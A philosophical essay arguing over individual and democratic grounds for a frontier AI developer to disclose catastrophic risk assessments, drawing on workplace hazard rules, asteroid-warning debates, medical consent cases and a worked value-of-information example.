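# Democratic and individual grounds for disclosing hazards that people cannot avert alone

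## Duties to disclose hazards that no one person can avert

A duty to disclose is an obligation to tell people something they do not know, whether or not they ask. A surgeon has this duty toward a patient who is deciding whether to have an operation, and in many places the seller of a house has it toward a buyer who has not noticed the damp. Hazard information is what someone knows about the likelihood, size and causes of a possible harm, and about ways to limit it.

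In these familiar cases, the person who hears of a hazard can avoid it, as when a patient refuses an operation or a buyer walks away. Some hazards can't be avoided this way. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI systems of its time, might learn that its next system has some chance of causing a catastrophe that would harm people who never bought or used the product, none of whom could avoid it alone. If people should be told about hazards so that they can protect themselves, that reason does not seem to apply here. Disclosure may still be owed if the members of a society have a right to decide together which dangers they will live with.

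### What a ground is

The ground of a duty is the reason that makes it a duty, and it determines the duty's scope and limits, including what can end it. Suppose a woman has to collect a child from school. If she has to because she promised the child's father, he can release her, but he can't if she has to because the child is four years old and nobody else is coming.

The legal philosopher Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, built a theory of rights on this relation. He holds that a person has a right when some aspect of that person's well-being is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason for holding someone else to be under a duty. The duty follows from the right, and one right can ground many duties, though not necessarily every duty that would help. A right to personal security, for example, forbids others to assault or imprison someone but does not oblige them to protect that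 person from every accident. The list of duties is never complete, because a change of circumstances can create a new duty from an old right. This matters for AI, where most of the circumstances are new.

Some duties also have a direction, meaning that they are owed to someone. The standard case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* is an employer who owes wages to an employee. If he does not pay, he wrongs her in particular, and she can expect an apology and her money. A rich person's duty to give to charity has no such direction, because no particular person can claim the gift. A developer that hides a danger may have wronged each person it did not tell, wronged the public as a body, or done something bad without wronging anyone.

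Individual grounds for disclosing a hazard, such as self-protection, planning, consent and honesty, rest on what others owe to each person as a separate person. Democratic, or political, grounds rest on people's standing as citizens who make law and hold power to account together. *On citizens' right to information* (Marciel, 2023) defends a right on democratic grounds, arguing that citizens should receive the information they need to exercise their political rights and liberties suitably. According to the summary in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the duties Marciel derives from this right fall on journalists and governments. An AI company is neither, so applying his argument to a developer would need a further argument.

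### The worker and the resident

In the United States, OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1994), a rule of the federal workplace safety regulator, requires employers to inform workers of chemical hazards through labels, safety data sheets and training. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights says employees must be able to describe the hazards of the products around them and know the measures that prevent injury. With that knowledge, a new worker who cleans metal parts with a toxic solvent can wear a mask, keep the door open, ask for a transfer or quit.

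The usual reasons for telling a worker about a hazard are individual, because each worker has her own health and makes her own decisions about it. *Ethical Principles*, from NIOSH, the US research institute for occupational health, lists access to information about toxic exposures under autonomy, as something workers need to make safe decisions. *The Right To Know In The Workplace* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1982) described a general consensus that workers have a right to know about health hazards, with a corresponding moral obligation to disclose them.

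In *The Case of the Burnside Foundry*, Gibson (1984) argued that nobody can give informed consent to a workplace hazard without an effective right to refuse it. Many workers have no such right in practice. Someone with rent due and no other job offer may be free to quit only in theory, and then, by Gibson's standard, staying on the job after reading a warning label is not consent. But even that worker can still protect herself by wearing a mask.

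A resident of a town far from the developer's offices is worse placed. If someone tells her that the company's next AI system might cause a catastrophe, she has no mask to wear and no job at the company to quit. She can cancel her subscription to the company's products, if she has one, but the system will run anyway. Moving to another town or country takes her no further from the harm. Gibson's condition fails completely here, since she has nothing to refuse. She can still make real use of the information by arranging her life around it, perhaps by visiting her parents sooner, but this doesn't change the hazard.

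Information about a hazard is actionable if people can use it to change whether the harm occurs, how bad it is or whether it reaches them. It is individually actionable if one person can do this alone, and collectively actionable if only many people acting together can. The solvent warning is individually actionable; the catastrophe warning is not, but it may be collectively actionable, because people can sometimes get a law passed if enough of them want it.

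People can act on the same facts alone for one purpose but only together for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* describes a city where heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. If the city published its accident figures, one pedestrian could use them to choose a quieter route, but she would need many others to join her to get a network of safe walkways built. The encyclopedia uses the case to make a related point about interests. One pedestrian's interest in the walkways is too small to oblige the city to build them, but the interest that all the pedestrians share may be large enough. If it is, they have a collective right that none of them holds alone.

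However, who can act on information does not determine the ground for disclosing it, because the reason to disclose it need not have anything to do with action. A friend who knows that a woman's husband is lying to her may owe her the truth even if she can change nothing by learning it. Similarly, someone could accept that the resident is helpless alone and still think that the developer owes her, as an individual, an honest account.

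### How the ground shapes the duty

Raz observed that the duties a right gives rise to depend partly on the reasons that justify it. The solvent example shows how much those duties can change with the justification.

If the reason for informing a worker about a solvent is to let her protect herself, she needs to know what the fumes do, which symptoms to watch for and which mask stops them. She does not need to know how many workers across the country have fallen ill or what a safer substitute costs. But if the legislature is considering a ban on the solvent, and the reason for informing her is that she and everyone else have a say in the matter, the national figures and the price of the substitute become essential, and information about masks hardly matters. Teachers and bus drivers who will never go near the solvent then have the same claim to the figures as she does, because they have the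 same vote.

The ground for disclosure also determines when it is due. The American rule, as reproduced in the US Forest Service's *Hazard Communications*, requires training when a worker first takes up an assignment and whenever a new hazard enters her work area. A training page from ICW Group, in a passage it presents as a citation from OSHA, explains that workers need the information before exposure to prevent harm, and that later training cannot serve this purpose. For citizens, the deadline is the decision. Raz thought that in modern states, with their enormous bureaucracies, the right to political participation justifies a duty on government to publish its plans and proposals before it decides on them, and its reasons afterwards, with exceptions for such things as defence secrets. He meant a moral duty, and noted that English law imposed no such legal one. A warning can meet one deadline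 and miss the other. For example, a worker warned on the morning of her first shift can still put on a mask, but the vote on the ban may have taken place a month before.

A right-holder who waives a right releases someone from a duty. A neighbour who invites a visitor into his house, for example, waives his claim that the visitor stay out. Raz held that a person who has received a promise can always waive it. But he thought that a right to education grounds a duty to provide each person with educational opportunities "whether he wishes it or not". Philosophers have long disagreed about such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, will theorists believe that the function of a right is to give its holder control over someone else's duty, so every right includes a power to waive that duty. Interest theorists believe that the function of a right is to protect its holder's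 interests, which leaves room for rights that nobody can waive, such as the right not to be a slave.

The two grounds for disclosure seem to differ in the weight they give to a person's wish not to know. A worker who should be told about the solvent because her life is hers to run has at least some case for declining to hear about it. But if citizens should be told because they will settle the law together, one citizen's wish not to know doesn't remove the duty to tell the others.

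### An invented example

The following case is invented, and its round numbers are there only to keep the reasoning easy to follow.

A developer plans to launch a new AI system. The public puts the chance that the system will cause a catastrophe at 1%. A nearly finished internal assessment will put the chance at either 10% or 0%. The public's estimate makes sense if people think there is a one in ten chance that the true figure is 10%. The assessment is sound and people would believe it, but nobody outside the company will see it unless the company discloses it. Only a law could stop the system. The company will not stop on its own, and no customer, neighbour or protester acting alone can make it. There is still time to pass a law before the launch, but there is no guarantee that one will pass.

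No real assessment would be this clear, and a real public would argue about whether to trust it. The simplification removes every obstacle to disclosure except the one at issue, that the resident can do nothing by herself. The result could also be 0%, in which case silence would leave people worrying needlessly and might lead them to pass a law against a harmless system.

The rest of the set-up is less far-fetched. Developers know more than the public about their models, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a reporting framework for models used in-house, partly to narrow that gap. Governments could be expected to act on a figure of 10%. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable,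 which would probably trigger mandatory safeguards. In the United States, the law that could stop the system is still mostly a proposal. *United States*, the lawyer Tam's late-2026 guide to the emerging rules, describes bills in Congress that would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous AI systems, but none is law yet.

If a developer alone knows how large such a risk is, does it owe that knowledge to people who cannot avert the risk individually, and if so, on what ground? There are four main answers.

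1. The developer owes no duty. A warning that the resident cannot use gives her a reason to be afraid and little else. Publishing might still be a decent thing to do, since an act can serve someone's interest and deserve praise, as Raz allows, without being a duty.

2. The developer still owes individuals the truth. The resident has a life to plan, and she may fairly object to a company that exposes her to a danger and hides its size from her, even if an honest company would have left her in just as much danger.

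3. The developer owes the truth to citizens as lawmakers. Only a law could stop the system, and in a democracy the law is the citizens' business, even when representatives write it. They cannot judge whether to demand one if they think the risk is 1% and it is really 10%.

4. Telling officials is enough. The developer should make an official disclosure, which means informing regulators or legislators in confidence, and leave it to them to act. Some AI law already has this shape. Under the EU AI Act, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities but not to the public. That duty covers incidents that have happened, however, and the developer in the example has only a forecast.

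Some of these answers are compatible. Someone can believe that the developer owes the resident the truth both because she is a person and because she is a citizen, though the two grounds may call for different information at different times. A defender of official disclosure can agree that the public should govern the risk and deny only that it must see the number to do so.

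## The case against warning people who can do nothing

People who study asteroids have argued over whether to warn the public of a catastrophe that nobody can prevent. In February 2003 Geoffrey Sommer of the RAND Corporation told a conference in Denver that there would be no sense in announcing such an impact. Amos (2003) reported his argument in *Preparing for The Big One*. "If an extinction-type impact is inevitable," Sommer said, "then ignorance for the populace is bliss." He reasoned that if nobody can intercept the asteroid or move people out of its way, a warning saves no one, and any panic or overreaction it causes still harms society.

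There is a humane case for the remark, callous as it sounds. Suppose astronomers find that an asteroid will end human life in ten years. If they keep quiet, people go on getting married and planting orchards, and these things stay about as good as they ever were. If they announce it, the same people die on the same day after ten much worse years. Nurses and farmers may see less reason to work, and others will go without care and food long before the asteroid arrives. According to The Independent's *Armageddon asteroids 'best kept secret'*, Sommer also feared that policy-makers would overreact, rushing to act even though nothing they did could help. An official who can spare everyone this without causing more deaths has a strong reason to keep quiet.

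### False alarms

Real astronomers would rarely be so certain. Their first observations of an asteroid fix its orbit only roughly, so an impact may look possible until further observations rule it out. In *Dealing with the Impact Hazard*, Morrison, Harris, Sommer and colleagues (2003) counted about one public warning, or rumour of one, each year. Apart from an asteroid with a small chance of hitting the Earth nearly a thousand years from now, no confirmed warning had lasted more than 24 hours. They expected most later warnings to prove false too.

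In his RAND dissertation, Sommer (2004) emphasized the costs of these false alarms. His cost-benefit model of the asteroid threat included the public's reaction to warnings, and he complained that other analysts often treated uncertain costs as if they did not exist. He also thought they confused the view before an event with the view after it. After a catastrophe everyone will wish that someone had warned them, but anyone judging a warning policy has to count all the warnings it would produce, including the many that come to nothing.

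*NEO News (02/27/04) Planetary Defense Part 3* (Morrison, 2004) summarises a talk in which Sommer argued that if false alarms reduced world output by even a tiny percentage, the loss would far exceed the direct benefits of finding dangerous asteroids. World output was then more than $40 trillion a year, so a fall of one hundredth of 1% would have cost over $4 billion. NASA was spending about $3 million a year on its search, according to *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (Morrison, 2005).

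Sommer saw three possible ways to reduce the harm from false alarms: control the information, search less, or show the public that a defence exists. His example of the third was the Patriot missiles that the United States sent to Israel during the 1991 Gulf War. By his account they never intercepted an Iraqi missile, yet they reduced fear and kept Israel out of the war. On this reasoning, a defence that doesn't work can still be useful, because fear is harmful whether or not it is justified.

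The point about false alarms applies more widely than the remark about certain doom, since a false alarm can be harmful even when people could have prevented the danger. If a developer announced a 10% risk for each of a dozen AI systems and none of them did any damage, people might ignore the announcement about the thirteenth. In a briefing note on weather warnings, Prepare Center (2023) describes a long-held view that false alarms make people sceptical of later warnings. A warning of a 10% risk isn't mistaken when nothing happens, because nothing should happen nine times out of ten, but people tired of warnings may still treat it as a mistake.

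### What the assessment is worth

Decision analysts calculate the value of information as the difference between how well someone can expect to do if she learns it before choosing and how well she can expect to do if she chooses without it. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applies this method to global catastrophic risks and observes that research is generally worth most when it has a substantial chance of informing a decision. Someone with only one option will take it whatever she learns, so by this measure the information is worth nothing to her.

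In the invented example, the developer's assessment has a one in ten chance of putting the risk at 10%, and will otherwise put it at 0%. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, in any unit, and a law certain to prevent it would cause a loss of 2, because people would have to do without the system.

| What the legislature knows | Expected loss without the law | Loss with the law | Better choice |
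|---|---|---|---|
| Only the public estimate of 1% | 1 | 2 | No law |
| The risk is 10% | 10 | 2 | Law |
| The risk is 0% | 0 | 2 | No law |

The resident cannot pass a law, so she faces only the losses that occur without one. Before the company discloses the assessment, she expects a loss of 1. Afterwards, she expects a loss of 10 with probability 0.1 and a loss of 0 with probability 0.9. The average is still 1, so the assessment is worth nothing to her.

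The legislature does better. Without the assessment, it passes no law and its expected loss is 1. With the assessment, it passes the law only if the risk is 10%, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2. The assessment is therefore worth 0.8 to the legislature.

Barrett's own formula values research by how much risk reduction each dollar buys, and it can give research a positive value even when the best option stays the same. But the formula still requires some option that reduces the risk, and the resident has none.

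Distress and disruption can reduce the assessment's value to the resident from zero to less than zero, but they don't always. If her fear were proportional to the risk, the assessment would leave her no more afraid on average, because the one in ten chance of being ten times as afraid would balance the nine in ten chance of losing her fear. Sommer's conclusion holds only if a 10% risk is more than ten times as bad to live with as a 1% risk. This is quite likely, because people mostly ignore small risks. A 1% risk may have no effect on daily life, while a 10% risk leads people to empty the shops.

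Only very great distress would change the answer for the legislature. When the risk is 10%, the law saves 8, so disclosure is worthwhile unless the harm from distress and disruption exceeds 8, which is four times the cost of the law. This assumes the law passes. If disclosure had only a one in four chance of leading to a law, the expected saving would be 2, and fairly ordinary disruption could outweigh it.

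### An asteroid that governments could deflect

Sommer assumed that nobody could intercept the asteroid or evacuate people in time. Both are jobs for governments, so he was describing a case in which people are helpless even when they act together. A person acting alone is helpless against any large asteroid, including one that a spacecraft could easily deflect. If individual helplessness were enough to justify secrecy, governments would have a reason to hide every dangerous asteroid they found, which Sommer's premise does not support.

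Morrison defended asteroid surveys on the ground that people could use the results, since with decades of warning it is possible in principle to deflect an asteroid and avoid the damage entirely. The Earth moves its own diameter in about seven minutes, so a spacecraft would only have to change the asteroid's arrival time by a few minutes. Nobody had the technology to do this when he wrote, but he expected the space-faring nations to find a way if an asteroid threatened a billion lives. In the talk that Morrison summarised, Sommer accepted that there was a strong case for finding the largest asteroids, those more than a kilometre across.

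The AI system in the example is much more like Morrison's asteroid than Sommer's. An asteroid arrives whether or not anybody wants it to, but the AI system will run only if the company launches it, and a law could stop the launch. The value-of-information argument therefore supports disclosure here, at least to the legislature. This might change if the company discovered the danger after strangers had copied the system and spread it around the world, when perhaps no law could recall it.

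The calculation doesn't show that the public has to see the assessment, because the legislature would gain the same 0.8 if it learned the figure in confidence. Morrison did give a practical reason to involve the public, arguing that planetary defence programmes need its understanding and support to last. That makes public knowledge a means of funding the programmes, and a government that could fund them another way wouldn't need the public to know.

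### Who decides that nothing can be done

Sommer's premise might hold in some cases, but someone has to decide which ones. Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University who studies disasters, spoke at the same conference and said that he would certainly want to know about the asteroid. "It's not up to some bureaucrat to keep that from me," he said.

One difficulty is that "nothing can be done" often means that nothing is worth doing. Suppose the law in the example cost 12 instead of 2. A legislature that accepted these numbers would not pass it even at a risk of 10%, because the expected loss would be only 10, so the assessment would be worth nothing to it. But how much people would give up to avoid a one in ten chance of catastrophe depends on what they value, and an engineer has no special authority on that. Morrison asked who would decide which impacts to let happen. He thought that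 if a small asteroid were heading for an almost empty part of Siberia, the decision makers, "whoever they are", would probably evacuate the few residents and let it strike. They might well be right, but the residents could reasonably expect to be told first. A developer that keeps a risk to itself because no government would pay to prevent it has made that decision for the government.

Whether people can do anything about a hazard also depends on when they learn of it. Clark Chapman, an asteroid scientist at the Denver meeting, was confident that people could push an asteroid off course but worried about comets from the outer solar system, which nobody sees until they are a year or less away. *Defending the Earth from Long-Period Comets and Sneaky Asteroids* (Nuth, Barbee and Leung, 2018) describes a comet that passed close to Mars less than 22 months after astronomers discovered it, and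 concludes that a quick response requires long preparation. So whether anyone can stop a comet that appears next year depends partly on what people build this year, and they won't build anything for a danger they have never heard of. Similarly, a company that withholds its assessment until the week before the launch can truthfully say that it is too late to pass a law.

To justify silence, the official must also be very sure that a warning wouldn't help. Suppose an impact is certain, the loss is again 100, and a warning would cause disruption with a harm of 2. A warning is then worth giving if there is more than a 2% chance that it will lead somebody to find a way of preventing the impact, so the official has to be at least 98% sure that it won't. If the harm from disruption would be 20, which isn't absurd for a world that knows when it will end, 80% is enough. But few people could honestly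 claim even that much confidence about a technology as new as advanced AI, where the possible remedies are as unfamiliar as the hazard.

Sommer's case is stronger when the impact itself is doubtful. If the chance of a collision is only 1%, even a perfect remedy saves an expected loss of 1, so a warning that costs 2 isn't worth it. This calculation favors waiting for better observations, but it leaves out that warnings can help produce them. Morrison and colleagues noted that astronomers said they made most of their announcements to stimulate further observations. If astronomers announced only larger risks, fewer people might look, and the doubt would last longer. A developer that publishes a tentative figure may likewise prompt outside researchers to check it.

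Sommer's dissertation gives a good reason not to leave the decision to the developer. It concludes that warning is a social function rather than a technical one, and that those who issue warnings should not stand to benefit from them. An astronomer who wants a bigger telescope, for example, has a motive to frighten people. The same rule should apply to those who decide against a warning, because a company about to launch a valuable product has an interest in concluding that the public can do nothing and is happier not knowing. Even someone who accepts the rest of Sommer's argument should want a person with no stake in the launch to decide whether to warn.

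SpaceNews reported on a workshop on asteroid warnings where Sommer also spoke. The report lists, among the drawbacks of ample warning, that it gives special interest groups the opportunity to form, generate dissent and start political action. An official planning for a disaster may well see this as a nuisance, but for someone who thinks the public should decide which risks to run, it is one of the main benefits.

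Secrecy would also undermine the reassurance that Sommer wanted to give people. According to Space Daily's *The Human Dimesions Of A Near-Earth Object Impact* (2003), Clarke warned that officials who withhold information for fear of hysteria may lose the public's trust. He said that five decades of disaster research had found that people rarely lose control. This is good evidence against panic, but calm people could still invest less or drift away from work.

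The trust problem is harder to get round, because concealment can spare people fear only as long as they don't suspect it. If people know that officials would hide an unstoppable asteroid, they can't take much comfort when officials say there isn't one. In the company example, an honest assessment would put the risk at 0% nine times out of ten and end a needless worry. But if the public believes the company would announce 0% whatever the assessment found, people learn nothing from the announcement and go on worrying about a 1% risk.

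### Knowing without preventing

The assessment's value to the resident came out as zero because the calculation counted only what she could do about the hazard. The same method can value information for her other choices. Suppose she is deciding whether to visit her parents this year or next. Going now would involve extra trouble and expense, which she counts as a loss of 0.3, but would be worth 5 to her if a catastrophe meant that there was no next year. At a risk of 1%, the visit has an expected benefit of 0.05 and she puts it off. At 10%, the expected benefit is 0.5 and she goes, gaining 0.2. There is a one in ten chance that the assessment will show a 10% risk, so it is worth 0.02 to her.

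This is tiny beside the legislature's 0.8, and a few bad nights' sleep might outweigh it. It would be far larger for someone who learned that an impact was certain in ten years, because almost all her long-term plans would change. Some people would still choose ten ordinary years without knowing, and perhaps they would be right. Others would much rather know, and an official who keeps the secret makes the choice for all of them. Some people would also want the truth even if they would do nothing differently. The calculation leaves out their wish, because it counts information only when it improves a choice.

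## What individuals are owed even when they cannot protect themselves

Few people today would excuse a doctor for hiding an incurable cancer from a patient on the grounds that the patient could do nothing about it. The Hippocratic advice, however, was to conceal most things and reveal "nothing of the patient's future or present condition", as quoted in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. If that advice was wrong, someone can have a claim to information that will not save her, and the resident's inability to avert a hazard does not automatically excuse the developer's silence.

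A resident's inability to protect herself from a hazard may excuse some failures to tell her about it, because people want hazard information for different reasons. She might want it to protect herself, to plan her life, or to accept or refuse a risk that someone else imposes on her. She might also not want to be deceived. Being unable to protect herself weakens some of these interests much more than others.

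### Protecting oneself

Sandman (2018), a risk-communication consultant, gives two reasons for putting a warning on a dangerous product. The label helps people avoid harm, and anyone who uses the product anyway does so knowingly. If no precaution works, a warning can't help anyone avoid harm, so self-protection is no reason to issue one.

Guidance from Australia's privacy regulator follows this logic. *Clinicians’ discretion to contact patients’ at‐risk relatives about their genetic risk* explains that clinicians may contact relatives only if the risk is serious and telling them could lessen or prevent it. A gene for an untreatable disease would not qualify. But the rule is for doctors who did nothing to create the danger, so it has no bearing on a company that creates one.

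People can protect themselves at least partly from many hazards. In late 1981 the research institute NIOSH had to decide whether to notify workers individually of the results of its mortality studies, which use the records of people who worked in the same place to look for links between their exposures and their deaths. Workers could not undo past exposures, but *Toxic ignorance and right-to-know in biomonitoring results communication* points out that such findings could have led to health screening. J. Donald Millar, then the institute's director, recalls in *The Right to Know in the Workplace: The Moral Dimension* that the lawyers advising him saw no legal duty to notify anyone and warned that doing so could create legal liabilities. An ethics committee at the institute's parent agency also advised him, and it found "a moral duty to inform".

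In *Notifying workers at risk*, Bayer (1986) says that both sides of the wider dispute argued mainly about clinical consequences, although he thought the real issue was how the burdens of uncertainty should be distributed among powerful interests. The resident would immediately lose an argument about clinical consequences, because no screening test exists for a catastrophe, so her claim has to rest on one of her other interests.

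### Planning a life

Someone who learns that she has a year to live may hand over her business, stop saving for retirement, decide against another child or spend the time with the children she has, though none of this treats the disease. People therefore have an interest in planning even when they cannot protect themselves, but it is less clear how much others must do to serve that interest.

The California Supreme Court's *Arato v. Avedon* (1993) concerned what doctors must tell a patient who is unlikely to survive. Miklos Arato, an electrical contractor and real estate developer, had surgery for pancreatic cancer, after which his doctors recommended chemotherapy and radiation. According to testimony, they told him that the disease was usually fatal, that the treatment was unproven, that he could decline it, and that a recurrence would be incurable. They did not tell him that only 5 to 10%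 of people with this cancer live for five years. He went through the treatment and died about a year after the operation.

His family argued that if he had known the figures, he would have refused the treatment and spent his last months at peace with them. They said he would also have put his affairs in order, and that because he did not, his contracting business failed and they suffered large real estate and tax losses. The jury found for the doctors, the Court of Appeal for the family, and the Supreme Court for the doctors.

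The California Supreme Court reasoned that the duty to inform a patient exists so that he can control his own body. The duty therefore covers treatment decisions, and a "physician is not the patient's financial adviser". A doctor may not misrepresent the patient's condition, but he need not volunteer every fact that might affect the patient's other interests. The family's lawyer complained to the Los Angeles Times (1993) that this gave doctors full discretion over what to tell dying patients.

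So even in medicine, where the case for telling people is strongest, the law gave very little protection to a patient's interest in planning. But the court was deciding when a family can sue. An open-ended legal duty would have left doctors guessing which facts mattered to each patient's business, which is why the state medical association's lawyer welcomed the ruling. A moral duty can be more modest, because a doctor can see that a dying man may have finances to settle without knowing anything about them. Arato's doctors arguably met this duty, since by their account he knew that the disease was usually fatal. The dispute was over whether they also owed him the survival statistics.

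### From one patient to a whole town

Unlike Arato's doctors, the developer has no relationship of care with the resident, would be addressing a whole population, and knows of a 10% chance rather than a near-certainty.

California's law of consent rests partly on the fact that patients depend on and trust their doctors, which creates a stronger obligation than strangers doing business have to each other. The resident has never put herself in the developer's care. Even the developer's customers can expect less than patients can, since the law generally does not require sellers to disclose everything relevant and check that the buyer has understood, according to the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

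But the developer, unlike Arato's doctors, is creating the danger that the resident faces. Suppose a factory leaks a chemical that gives everyone in a town a one in ten chance of an incurable cancer. The managers are not the townspeople's doctors, and knowing won't help anybody escape the disease. Most people would still think that the managers should tell the town, and would judge them more harshly for keeping quiet than they would a passing scientist who noticed the leak and said nothing. Part of this judgement probably comes from wanting the factory to pay compensation, which nobody can claim for a leak they have never heard of. A catastrophe might leave nobody to pay or be paid, so that part doesn't carry over to the developer. But the developer, like the managers, has changed people's prospects while they go on making plans based on the old ones.

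The number of people at risk matters less than it seems to. A doctor can talk to his patient and judge how much he wants to hear, as Arato's doctors did when they concluded that he had as much information as he wished. A developer can only publish, which also reaches people who would rather not know. This may be a reason to publish carefully, and some people may have a claim to be spared the news, but it is hard to see why the resident should lose her claim to be told because her neighbours have one too.

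A shared danger strengthens the case for giving a figure in one respect. The California court distrusted survival statistics because they describe a population and reveal little about one patient's fate. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, discusses a similar problem using the example of a toxin that makes 25% of people ill. If only people with some unknown trait fall ill, no individual has a 25% chance, since each of them either has the trait or does not. But if a catastrophe would reach the resident and all her neighbours together, a 10% risk for the town is also a 10% risk for her.

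The difference in certainty does weaken the resident's claim. Suppose she could make 100 changes to her plans, such as retiring early or seeing an old friend sooner. Each would be worth 100 to her if the catastrophe happened and nothing otherwise, and they would require sacrifices of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. A change is worth making if the sacrifice is less than the risk multiplied by 100. At a risk of 1%, no change is worth making. At 10%, nine are worth making, for a total expected gain of 45. At 90%, roughly the risk that the five-year figures implied for someone with Arato's disease, 89 changes are worth making, for a gain of 4,005. On these numbers, the news is worth 89 times as much to the dying patient as to a resident facing a 10% risk.

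Some plans matter far more than others. A couple deciding whether to have a child might regard a 10% chance of catastrophe as the most important fact anyone could give them. The figure would change most other people's plans very little, so their interest in planning supports a duty to tell them, but not a very weighty one.

### Consenting to a risk that others impose

A surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate, and the patient can't give it without knowing the risks. The patient can also refuse, and the surgeon then has to stop. If a company needed the same permission from everyone it exposed to a possible catastrophe, it would have to tell them how likely the catastrophe was, but any one of them could also cancel the launch.

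In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that consent is the wrong model when an organisation deals with affected people as a group. Nobody can say precisely who the affected people are. Consent also implies a personal veto, which can't realistically be given to everyone an engineering project affects. If one person in a million refused, a country of 50 million people would produce about 50 refusals, and one would be enough to stop the project.

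The difficulty would remain even if no one were stubborn. Suppose the AI system might find a treatment for a disease that will otherwise kill a particular man. Cancelling the launch exposes him to a risk he never agreed to. If the resident can veto the launch and the man can veto the delay, no decision can satisfy both.

Hansson gave most weight to a different objection. Asking for consent means presenting people with a finished proposal to accept or reject, but he thought the public should take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives. If he is right, even a workable system of vetoes would give the public too little say. The resident might prefer a launch with fewer capabilities or a launch in two years' time, and she could not express that by answering yes or no.

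His conclusion leaves room for consent between a company and individual customers or employees. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016) report that several authors have proposed using informed consent for decisions about new nanomaterials, whose hazards are still poorly understood. Informed consent may make sense for a worker who can decline to handle the material. It would not help a developer's employee who objects to the launch, because he would still be in danger if he left the company.

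Governments already impose many risks without asking each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of changes to traffic rules, which can greatly affect the number of accidents but which nobody thinks require every citizen's consent. It also considers studies of anonymised health records, where the main danger is a security breach, a risk few patients could assess. It suggests that asking each patient for consent may protect nobody, and that legal and technical safeguards would protect patients better, with a democratic decision about any remaining risk.

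O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, gives good reasons not to weaken the idea of consent so that people who know about a risk and don't protest count as accepting it. They may not protest because they haven't noticed what is happening, are cynical, or fear what will happen if they object. She also argues that people consent only to what has been described to them, and not automatically to its consequences. Subscribing to a chatbot is therefore not agreeing to a chance of catastrophe, and a neighbour who doesn't subscribe has not consented to any of this.

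### A right that doesn't depend on consent

A company is not free to impose any risk it likes just because consent fails. Steigleder argues that each person has a right that others not put her at risk of harm unless they have a good enough reason. In his example, Smith and Jones find a pistol on a table, and neither knows whether it is loaded. On a whim, Smith aims it at Jones and pulls the trigger, and it turns out to be empty. Smith has still acted wrongly, because he had to assume that it might be loaded, and he would have acted wrongly even if Jones had not noticed.

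The right has limits, since people could hardly do anything if they had to avoid every risk to others. Steigleder generally permits risks of moderate or fully compensable harm, and risks that a careful person can control, such as those of driving. He forbids some risks, including those with catastrophic potential, unless a sufficient reason justifies them. One such reason is the informed and voluntary agreement of the people affected. Another is that imposing the risk protects more important rights, though this applies only in emergencies. A lasting practice can also be justified if it spares people greater risks and leaves each of them better protected overall. He does not allow a practice that endangers some people merely to improve the opportunities of others.

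A developer might claim that its system meets this last condition because its medical discoveries would save lives. Suppose the system would spare everybody a 3% risk of dying of disease. That benefit might justify a 1% risk of catastrophe but not a 10% risk. Whether the launch violates the resident's right therefore depends on the catastrophe risk given in the unpublished assessment.

It doesn't follow that the developer must give her the number. Steigleder's right protects people from being exposed to risk, not from being unaware of it, and Jones would be no safer if Smith announced what he was about to do. If the launch isn't sufficiently justified, the developer should cancel it, and publishing the assessment wouldn't make it acceptable. If it is, the launch doesn't wrong the resident in this way, whether or not anyone tells her about the risk.

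The right does support a check on the developer's reasons by somebody who could stop the launch. Steigleder concedes that his condition for lasting practices is open to abuse, and a company that stands to profit is badly placed to apply it to itself. He also thinks that the largest risks should be regulated nationally or internationally, and that the state has a duty to protect the people exposed. A regulator could protect them after reading the assessment in confidence. So a right that belongs to each individual may require disclosure only to officials, at least if they can be trusted to act on what they learn.

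### Deceiving people and keeping quiet

People who can't protect themselves have no less interest in not being deceived. Lying to a patient whose disease is incurable is no better than lying to one whom treatment would save, and many people would think it worse. Doctors may sometimes withhold information if they reasonably believe it would harm the patient, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that even then outright lies are surely still forbidden. The court in Arato's case likewise allowed doctors not to volunteer some facts but did not allow them to misrepresent his condition.

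On a simple view, a liar wrongs the person he lies to by using her trust to control what she believes, whether or not she could have acted on the truth. Lies also destroy public trust in doctors when people discover them, but that can't fully explain why lying is wrong, because a lie that nobody will ever discover still seems wrong.

The developer's clearest violation would be to announce a risk of 1% after its own assessment has put it at 10%. But it can also deceive people without saying anything false. If it published an honest estimate of 1% last year, people may still be relying on that figure, so the company has to correct or withdraw it. A long safety report that leaves out the new assessment is also deceptive, even if every sentence is true, because readers will assume that it contains the most important thing the company knows.

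A company that has never said anything about the risk, however, has neither caused nor encouraged the resident's belief that the risk is 1%. The duty not to deceive therefore oddly requires a company that has been open about its risks to keep the public up to date, but requires no disclosure from a secretive competitor.

The company may not be able to keep its assessment secret through silence alone. In the invented example, it would surely publish an assessment that put the risk at 0%, because that would be excellent publicity. If people knew that the assessment was finished and the company would not discuss it, they could work out that the figure was probably 10%. Silence therefore keeps them in the dark only while they don't know about the assessment. To preserve the secret, the company may eventually have to deny that the assessment exists, which would be a lie.

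Even so, a duty to volunteer the truth needs a further reason. Doctors are expected to correct a patient's mistakes about his illness, even mistakes they did not cause. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a rule against deceit and similar abuses cannot explain this. The doctor's responsibility for the patient is a more likely explanation. For the developer, the equivalent reason is that it creates the danger and so upsets the resident's plans.

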